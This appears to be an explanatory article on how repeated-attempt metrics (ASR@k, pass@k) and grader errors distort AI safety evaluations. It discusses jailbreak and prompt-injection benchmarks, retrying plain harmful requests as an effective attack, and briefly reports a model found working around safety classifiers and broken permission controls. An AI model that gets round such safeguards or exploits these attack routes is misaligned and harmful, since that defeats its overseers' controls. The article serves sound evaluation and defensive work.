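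DeepSeek-R1's results on 60 StrongReject prompts show how much the choice of metric matters. Its Safe@1 was 93.7%, its ConsSafe@5 98.3% and its Safe@5 78.3%. A reader who saw only "98.3% safe over five samples" would know that 59 of the 60 prompts passed the vote, but not that 13 had produced at least one unsafe response.

The label "ASR@k" also does not reliably show which rule a paper used. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as broken only if all k attempts succeed, to measure how consistently a jailbreak works. For a prompt on which half of all attempts succeed, the success rate over five attempts is 97% under the usual rule, which requires only one success, and 3% under this one. The usual rate rises with k while the all-k rate falls, so a graph of ASR against k can show which one a paper reports.

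"ASR" can be ambiguous even without a k. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the security of AI agents, calculates ASR as successful attacks divided by attempts, and reports pass^k separately as a measure of reliability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that in jailbreak research, ASR normally means the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded, however many attempts that took.

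### Common mistakes

The estimators assume that n is the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SafeChain) describes what happens if n is instead the number of unit tests run on one program. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Neither program works, so each should count as one failed attempt. The paper reports that the error inflates scores by 0.85 to 0.97, but those figures come from simulated agents and don't show how common or how large the error is in practice. A small trial with a real agent shows more clearly that a high test pass rate doesn't mean the tasks were solved. On five repository tasks, the agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task.

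The paper's remedy, "reliability@k", brings back the naming problem. The paper describes it as the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, but the formula still gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that fails half the time would have a reliability@5 of 97%.

Separate attempts are also not always independent. Li and colleagues reset the database and tools before every attempt, because an agent's earlier changes would otherwise alter the task. An attacker who learns from each refusal also breaks the independence assumption, since p then changes from one attempt to the next. If the attacker stops at the first success, n is random, so the formulas based on a fixed n no longer apply. The tester can still count how many requests the attacker succeeded on within a stated maximum number of attempts.

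Comparing results for different values of k is probably the most damaging mistake, because the any-of-k rate rises with k even if nothing else changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. In the paper's experiments on the open model Vicuna, one attack beat another by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other could use only one. When each could use at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The change also altered how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

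Chouldechova and colleagues found a larger mismatch in the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on decoding settings. That paper reported a success rate of 89% for varying the settings and picking the best of 392 responses to each request, against 31% for a well-known jailbreak method with a single response to each. Even a prompt with a failure rate of 0.01 would produce at least one failure in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

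Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses to each prompt at each setting. The failure rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to produce a failure, but raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce at least one failure in 49 attempts. Much of the apparent effect of decoding settings therefore came from counting a prompt as a failure if any of its responses failed.

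One study recommends that any new jailbreak scored by its best of k attempts should have to beat k plain repetitions of the original request. For Llama 2 7B, 50 repetitions at temperature 2 succeeded at least once on 83% of 160 requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same requests, with about as many attempts. The two studies used different graders, and many of the requests weren't clearly harmful, so the similar rates are only suggestive evidence that repetition works about as well as the jailbreak.

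People can make the same mistake when they combine two systems. Running each system once gives two attempts, so the fair comparison is with two runs of one system. Magnuson and colleagues compared a coding agent that used ordinary shell commands with one that used a debugger. After one run of each, the two seemed to solve different problems, which suggested that their skills were complementary. But two runs of the shell agent solved more problems than one run of each agent, by 62.7% to 60.3% with the Nemotron model and by 64.7% to 60.0% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

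Even in an otherwise fair comparison, a tester can make the results look better by choosing k after seeing them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises testers to fix the numbers of attempts in advance and report the rate at each.

Finally, pass@k reflects what users will get only if someone can recognise the good answer. Chen and colleagues' Codex paper describes it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k programs. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one program per problem, and 77.5% with 100 programs and the tests to choose between them. When the researchers instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved only 44.5%. A user who couldn't tell the 100 programs apart would have to pick one at random, and would succeed only at the single-attempt rate.

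Whether someone has to pick out the successful attempt for harm to occur depends on the type of harm. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions 100 times and gets one correct answer among several wrong ones may not know which to trust, so ASR@k can overstate what that person gains. But if an agent deletes a customer's files on one run in 100, the harm occurs even if nobody identifies the run that caused it.

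## Why safety reports count repeated attempts

The any-of-k failure rate is never lower than the failure rate for one attempt, so a developer who reports it makes its own model look less safe. There are four common reasons for counting repeated attempts anyway. Each reason assumes something about how people use the model, and the four reasons don't all support the same statistic.

| Reason | Statistic it supports |
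|---|---|
| An attacker can try again | any-of-k rate, with k set by the attacker's opportunities |
| A deployed model answers many similar requests | expected number of failures |
| A dangerous capability matters even if it is rare | any-of-k rate, if the user can recognise a success |
| An agent can err many times within one task | average failure rate per complete task |

### An attacker can try again

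Someone who asks for something harmful and gets a refusal can send the request again. The any-of-k rate describes this risk for an attacker who can make k attempts.

Repeating a failed attack doesn't always help the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security firm. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. The attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Many of the failed attacks must therefore have had a much lower chance per attempt, or none.

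The company that runs a model may also notice repeated attempts. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company argues that real attackers usually can't make many attempts, because each one raises the chance of detection. (A system card is a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.)

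A simple calculation shows how much detection helps. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failed attempt the company blocks the attacker with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the block is

P(success) = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. That is close to the 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts. Detection therefore limits the number of attempts, but the success rate over repeated attempts still matters. An attacker who can open new accounts gets more attempts, and nobody can block an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer.

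A prompt injection in an email may get only one chance, because the victim's agent may read the email only once. The single-attempt success rate is therefore the right measure for an attacker who wants one particular person's data. But an attacker who would accept anyone's data can send the same email to many people. If a thousand agents read it and the attack works 0.1% of the time, it would compromise one agent on average and have a 63% chance of compromising at least one. Anthropic writes that an email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it, but that would be true only if the attack always worked.

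### A deployed model answers many similar requests

A popular model may receive the same kind of request millions of times from different people. The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by their average failure rate, even if the outcomes aren't independent.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests. Anthropic ran this test with nearly the same standing instructions the model receives on Claude.ai. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 2,900 harmful responses. A model that failed a tenth as often would produce about 290, but both models would be practically certain to fail at least once, so their any-of-k rates would be almost the same.

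The estimate of 2,900 assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people actually send. It could be too high, because Anthropic tested the model without the real-time monitoring it uses in production, or too low, because some people write their requests to get around safety training.

The any-of-k rate is still useful to an operator for whom even one failure would be a disaster. To keep the chance of any failure in a million independent requests below 1%, that operator would need a per-request failure rate below about one in 100 million.

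### A dangerous capability matters even if it is rare

Some safety tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious damage. Pogorelec describes one such test on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With its cybersecurity safeguards off, Haiku 5.5 exploited a flaw well enough to execute arbitrary code in four of 410 runs.

At a success rate of about 1%, someone who ran the model 100 times would have a 62% chance of at least one success, assuming all the flaws were equally difficult and the runs were independent. If all four successes involved the same flaw, the chance would be much higher for that flaw and might be zero for the others.

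The any-of-k rate suits this test because an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works. It is less suitable for dangerous instructions that the user can't check, and it is misleading when a guess could succeed. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

Some capability tests use repeated runs but don't report an any-of-k rate. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic tested whether the model could run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. It used a version of Mythos 5.1 with less safety training, and ran each of two scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels. It reported median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 for the two scenarios at the highest level.

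With eight runs, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest scores, so a model that ran an excellent campaign three times and a useless one five times would get a low score. If one effective campaign is enough to cause harm, the best score, or the share of runs above a danger threshold, would be more informative. The choice of statistic probably made little difference for Mythos 5.1, because at least half of its runs were close to the maximum. Anthropic considers the test saturated, and also treats the result as inconclusive because another model simulated the targets.

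### An agent can err many times in one task

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and an error at any step can cause harm. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful error is about 9.5%.

Steps within a task are rarely independent, though, because each one builds on the steps before it. An agent that misunderstands its permissions at the start may make the same mistake at every step, while one that understands them may make none. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

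A tester can avoid this problem by running the whole task and recording whether anything harmful happened. The average failure rate per task then includes every step. BARC-Bench, for example, scores complete tasks. The tester needs an any-of-k formula only if someone will also repeat the task. However, the test tasks should be about as long as real ones, because a short test gives an agent fewer chances to err.

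Developers can also measure errors during real use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls. These and some related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is roughly one response. If the rate is the same in long tasks, a task with 200 completions would have at most a 2% chance of including such a case, whether or not the completions are independent. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day could see up to 200 cases a day.

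### What developers report

The Fable 5.1 card shows how many different statistics one developer may use. The table lists some of its tests with repeated runs.

| Test | Repetition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | average refusal rate |
| Influence campaigns | 2 scenarios, 8 runs each at the hardest level | median score |
| Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | any-of-k rate for k = 1, 10 and 15 |
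| Prompt injection through a graphical screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | share of attempts and share of scenarios |
| Prompt injection in a browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | share of attempts and share of scenarios |

In the coding test, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, so it failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 runs. Those failures could have come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59, so the any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. Anthropic has the data to calculate this rate, and publishing it would show whether a malicious user could get help with only a few of the requests or with nearly all of them.

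Anthropic doesn't state how many times it ran each task in a separate test of 112 malicious computer-use tasks. Mythos 5.1's refusal rate of 85.71% matches 96 refusals in 112 runs, so Anthropic may have run each task only once.

The browser test gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.6%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. Together, the two figures show that the vulnerability was concentrated in a few scenarios, which a developer can examine. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded.

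The two measures can also rank models differently. In the graphical-screen test, also without the extra safeguards, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, with reasoning on for both. Fable 5.1 had fewer failures, but they were in two scenarios, while all of Opus 5's were in one. Anthropic is right to treat the difference as noise.

Gray Swan created its benchmark with help from several model developers and two government testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make models leak private data, destroy files or take other harmful actions. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on many models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attacker would succeed at least once in k attempts.

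| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at k = 15, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. But Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. It also tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 without the graphical scenarios, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1. At k = 15, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in those scenarios, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

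Fable 5.1's results depend on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself, and one in the 1,653 that a safety classifier passed to an older model. If Gray Swan repeated the test, it could easily record three successes or eight, which would make the rate at k = 15 about 0.6% or 1.7%. The difference from Opus 5 is still too large to be chance, since Opus 5's rate of 0.4% would mean nearly 30 successes in the same number of runs.

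For Fable 5, Anthropic gives a success rate of 0.6% at k = 1, but also reports that attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs handled by the older model and 1.43% of those Fable 5 handled itself. Any average of those two rates would be between 1.13% and 1.43%, not 0.6%. Perhaps one calculation averaged over scenarios and the other over runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI has reported single scores instead. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which gave a robustness score for known attacks on connectors (links between the model and other services). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a later card with separate results for two kinds of attack. Attacks sent directly in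 a chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. If the second figure is the share of single attempts that the model resisted, the share of indirect attacks that succeed at least once in 10 attempts could be as low as 2.9%, if the same attacks always succeed and the rest always fail, or as high as 25%, if all attacks are equally likely to succeed. The single score doesn't show which figure is closer to the true rate.

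Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported in its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. The system card for that release also covers prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Three meanings of "attempt"

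An "attempt" can mean different things, even within one system card.

- The tester sends exactly the same prompt again. Only the model's random variation can change the outcome (or the grader's, if the grader also varies).
- The tester uses a different attack text with the same goal. The outcome can change because one text works better than another.
- The attacker changes the attack after seeing how the model responds. The chance of success then depends on how quickly the attacker learns.

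Only repeated attempts with the same prompt measure how much a model's responses to that prompt vary. When the attempts use different prompts, the chance that at least one succeeds can rise with the number of attempts even if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Suppose a tester has 49 attack texts for a scenario, one of which always works while the others never do. Choosing one text at random succeeds 2% of the time, and trying 15 different ones succeeds 31% of the time, only because 15 texts are more likely to include the one that works.

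Gray Swan's benchmark has about 49 attacks per scenario, and the 7,124 runs on Fable 5.1 amount to about four per attack, so fifteen attempts presumably include different texts. Gray Swan could separate random variation from differences between texts by checking how often the same text succeeds in some runs and fails in others, but the published rates combine the two. Anthropic's browser test may come closer to measuring random variation alone, since its attacks were written in advance, but Anthropic doesn't state whether all ten attempts in a scenario used the same text.

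Developers have good reasons to use attackers that learn. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so it trained a model to find new attacks. Tests that use learning attackers are better at finding weaknesses, but their results measure the attacker's skill as well as the model's safety. A rise in the success rate between the tenth attempt and the hundredth could be due to luck or a better attack.

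The simplest way for a tester to find out how much of the risk comes from random variation is to save the attacker's prompts and send each one several times, using a new conversation each time.

### Choosing k

Critics can object that the choice of k is arbitrary. A headline could accurately report Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 as 5%, 34% or 63%, depending on k. A developer could choose a small k to make its model look safe, or a rival could choose a large one to make it look dangerous.

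The choice of k matters less for comparing models when failures are very rare. If k × p is much smaller than 1, the any-of-k rate is close to k × p, so a larger k raises every model's rate by about the same factor and mainly makes the rates look more alarming. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's rate is about five times Fable 5.1's at both k = 10 and k = 15.

When failures are common, allowing a large number of attempts (k) can hide real differences between models. In the Fable 5.1 card's hardest coding test, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in at least 36 of 40 scenarios against every model without extra safeguards, although the success rate per attempt ranged from 19% to 91%.

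If an attacker can make 200 attempts, it is fair to conclude that none of those models is safe. But in most situations the attacker has fewer attempts, so the success rate per attempt still matters. Under the earlier formula, with a 10% chance of being blocked after each failed attempt, an attacker would eventually succeed 91% of the time against a model where each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but only 34% of the time against one where that chance is 5%.

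The number of scenarios can limit precision more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks through a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates match 11/14 and 8/14 after rounding, and the Fable 5.1 card uses 14 scenarios for the same kind of test. If Opus 4.6's test also had 14, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 11 to 8, and a difference of one scenario would change either rate by about 7 percentage points.

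It is best to report both the per-attempt rate and the any-of-k rate for several values of k, and to explain what kind of attacker each value represents. For example, k = 1 could represent an attacker whose email an agent reads once, and k = 10 could represent a person who retries a few times before giving up. A reader with a different attacker in mind can then choose the most relevant figure.

### When attack success rates can be compared

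Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They focus on jailbreaks, but their argument applies to other safety tests too.

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients who take a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% of those who get the standard one. These figures describe what happened in the study, but claiming that the new treatment is better also assumes that the result will hold for future patients and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better". No competent researcher would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that the equivalent mistake is common in jailbreak research.

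They distinguish the measured success rate from the underlying probability that it estimates. To define that probability, a tester has to specify three things:

1. what counts as a success;
2. which harmful goals the test is about, and how often each one occurs;
3. the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

The tester also has to state how attempts on one goal combine into a single result, for example by counting the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities, and measurement validity means that the measured rates accurately estimate those probabilities.

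The earlier comparison, 89% for the best of 392 responses against 31% for a single response, fails the first condition. The rival jailbreak method produced a series of 500 attack texts for each request, but the researchers sampled only one response, to the last text. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of those texts and counted a success if any of them worked.

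That would give both methods the same number of attempts, but not necessarily the same computing power. An attacker may need much more computing power to produce 392 new attack texts than to draw 392 responses to a plain request. If an attacker's computing power is limited, comparing the methods at equal computing power would be more useful, and it could change which method does better. The original comparison is still flawed because it equalised neither attempts nor computing power.

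Even when two tests allow the same number of attempts, k, their success rates may not measure what they are meant to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another group's large study of jailbreaks. Without any jailbreak, the prompts had success rates of 31% to 52%, and above 80% in some categories, partly because many of them weren't harmful. They included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in that category, but this would show little about its safety.

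The grader can also bias a comparison. In one example, two systems both fail half the time, and the grader grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the measured failure rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

The definition of an unsafe response has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. A tester could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

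The same conditions apply to system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at k = 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark, citing the model's own card. In the Fable 5.1 card, the rate for Opus 5 at the same k is 4.8%. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and began to include responses from older models when a safety classifier intervened. Comparing the old figure for Opus 5 with the new one for Fable 5.1 would suggest that the rate had halved, from 2.0% to 1.0%. On the same version of the test, it fell by almost 80%, from 4.8% to 1.0%.

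To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic reported results only for models that the competitors had not targeted when writing their attacks, because attacks tailored to a model usually work better on it than on others. Anthropic also corrected a mistake by Gray Swan, which had labelled some results for Claude 5 models in earlier cards as "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered. Reasoning can change safety results substantially, so anyone who relied on those labels would have compared the wrong settings.

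Chouldechova and colleagues accept attack testing that only looks for examples of failure. A tester who wants to show that a safeguard can fail needs only one harmful response, so the number of attempts matters little. It matters when the tester uses a rate to claim that one system is safer than another. Readers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterward, because researchers rarely save enough detail to recalculate the rate another way. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for this reason. If testers published the label for every attempt, along with its prompt and settings, readers could calculate the rate for any number of attempts up to the total made.

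## How errors by the grader distort repeated-sample results

A measured failure rate is the rate at which a grader labels responses unsafe. Graders sometimes mislabel a response or label the same response differently on different occasions. These errors may matter little if a tester grades one response per prompt, but they matter much more if the tester grades 100 and counts the prompt as a failure when the grader flags any of them.

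### Separating the response from the verdict

Suppose a grader labels half of the responses to a prompt unsafe. The model may have given a clearly harmful answer half the time, or it may have given the same borderline answer every time, which the grader flags half the time. With one verdict per response, the tester can't tell which happened. Grading each response twice would show the difference. The two verdicts on a response always match if only the model varies, but differ half the time if only the grader varies.

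More generally, let g be the probability that the grader flags a particular response. For one prompt,

variance of verdicts = variance of g between responses + average of g(1 − g) within responses

The last term is the verdict variance, which comes from the grader alone. Two independent gradings of the same response disagree with probability 2g(1 − g), so a tester can estimate the verdict variance as half the disagreement rate.

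### Grading the same text again

Larsen graded each response only once, but many responses at temperature zero were identical, so the grader in effect labeled the same text several times. For Llama 3.1 8B, 643 prompts each produced five identical responses, and the Claude 3.5 Haiku grader gave mixed labels on one of those prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the grader. If the grader was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, the total would be about 51, but responses that repeat exactly may not be typical. A grader can also be much less consistent on one model's responses than on another's, as it was here with Qwen and Llama.

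Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, 13.3% of one model's verdicts and 13.9% of the other's differed from that model's most common verdict on the same question. At temperature zero, with ten repetitions, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, and a grader may favour whichever comes first, so order may explain some of the remaining variation.

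*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four Google and Anthropic graders ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader and the benchmark. Both experiments compared the quality of answers, which is often harder than recognising a plain refusal, so safety verdicts may vary less. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), three rounds of grading the same responses gave nearly the same average safety scores. But an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, and an any-of-k rate depends on individual verdicts.

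### False alarms add up over k attempts

Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the grader flags a safe response. If a model gives only safe responses and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k responses is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| False-alarm rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
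| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

A grader that labels 99% of safe responses correctly will make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of prompts at k = 100. Keeping that figure below 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. With the same 1% error rate, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a figure of 39.5% for k = 50. They advise testing a grader not only on single responses but also on the whole procedure that turns k responses into one result.

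The 63% figure applies only if every prompt is equally likely to cause a false alarm. A grader that flags every response to one prompt in 100, and none to the rest, also has an average false-alarm rate of 1%. But it makes a safe model appear to fail on only 1% of prompts, for any k.

Missed failures often distort an any-of-k rate less, because the grader has several chances to detect a failure when a prompt fails repeatedly. If a prompt fails 5% of the time and the grader misses one failure in five, the measured ASR@100 is 98.3% instead of 99.4%.

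When failures are rare, most of a grader's flags can be false. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of attempts, and the grader catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of safe responses. In 100,000 responses, it would flag 90 real failures and 999 safe responses, so only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the grader can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, and counted how many requests succeeded at least once.

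| Grader | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Search for known refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal human reading | about 42% |

Some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Suppose that 21 of the 50 requests (42%) produced a harmful response, and that a grader wrongly flagged 1% of the safe responses to the other 29. The grader would report harmful responses for about 39 requests, or 79%, nearly double the true rate.

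False alarms can also change which attack looks strongest. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, all of which an automated grader had flagged. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 responses per request had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that humans confirmed.

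That correction suits a request with one flagged response. If precision is 30% and errors are independent, five flagged responses to the same request would include at least one real failure 83% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They also report that four other graders did little better than chance, but that result applies only to responses that a grader had already flagged, which excludes most plain refusals, the much easier responses to label.

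When graders judge AI agents, their errors can all go in the same direction. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked samples of two graders' verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. They agreed with 94% of one grader's verdicts and 98% of the other's. In every disagreement, the grader had recorded a success that hadn't happened.

### Requiring every verdict to agree

A tester can also grade one response k times and count it as a failure only if every verdict is "unsafe". Missed failures, rather than false alarms, then become more likely as k grows. A grader that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 60% of the time. If the grader flags a borderline response half the time, it will almost never flag that response ten times in a row.

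Monteuuis and colleagues measured this effect in *The Great Pretender*, using two versions of Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to label unsafe text, as graders. Their all-of-k score counts an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful. Raising k from one to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. When the grader ran at temperature zero, the drop disappeared in every combination.

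The score therefore largely measures the grader. The models under attack usually ran at a temperature of 0.5, so ten new responses would probably have varied even if the grader had been consistent. The absence of any drop suggests that all ten verdicts were on the same response. To find out whether a jailbreak works reliably, a tester needs to grade ten separate responses.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but verdicts alone can't establish that. In their example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, and each borderline response has a 50% chance of a harmful verdict each time it is graded. Grading each response once gives an average success rate of 85%, while requiring ten harmful verdicts per response gives about 70%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many of the borderline responses are actually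 harmful, which only an independent check could determine.

The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of the grader's temperature. The introduction says that raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section instead reports falls of 15 to 54 points, the largest being from 86% to 32% when ten verdicts had to agree. A fall makes more sense when all the verdicts must agree, because a less consistent grader is less likely to repeat a verdict ten times. The size of these effects is uncertain, since the results may rest on only ten prompts. The result at temperature zero doesn't depend on the number of prompts, because a grader that always repeats its verdict can't cause a drop.

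### When two graders disagree

Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two graders gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 responses, but because both labelled most responses as refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two graders achieve, was 0.62 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

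The graders agreed much less often about full compliance, the label that matters most for safety. Of the 3,453 responses that got this label from at least one grader, only 1,417 (41%) got it from both. Claude gave it to 940 responses that Llama 70B labelled as refusals.

The choice of grader also changed the flip rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts flipped when Llama 70B graded the responses and 27.3% when Claude did. Llama 70B ran at temperature zero and Claude at 1.0, so random verdicts from Claude should have added flips and can't explain its lower rate. The two graders probably use different thresholds between labels.

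When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this drop doesn't measure grader noise. Both graders may make the same mistake, and they may disagree because a response is borderline, which is real variation in the model. Removing 11% of the responses also leaves fewer chances to observe a flip.

### Comparing the remedies

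How well a remedy works depends on whether the grader's errors are random or systematic. The table shows how often a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at k = 100 if the grader's false-alarm rate is 1%. In the middle column, every safe response has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each time the grader labels it. In the last column, the grader always flags certain texts, which make up 1% of safe responses.

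| Remedy | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| Grader at temperature zero | 0% | 63% |
| Majority of three verdicts | 2.9% | 63% |
| Human review of every flag | 0% | 0% |
| Correction with exact error rates | about 0% | about 0% |

These figures assume that the human reviewers make no mistakes and that a grader at temperature zero always gives its most likely label, but neither assumption holds in practice.

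Repeated grading can't remove systematic errors, because the grader makes the same mistake each time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models that graded essays. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated gradings came from running the graders at a temperature of 0.7. But lowering the temperature to zero changed their average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so a grader that was too harsh or lenient stayed that way. The paper concludes that repeating the grading makes a biased estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

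Running the grader at temperature zero is the easiest way to reduce random variation in its verdicts. It also hides borderline cases, because a response that the grader would flag 45% of the time at a higher temperature looks the same as one it would never flag.

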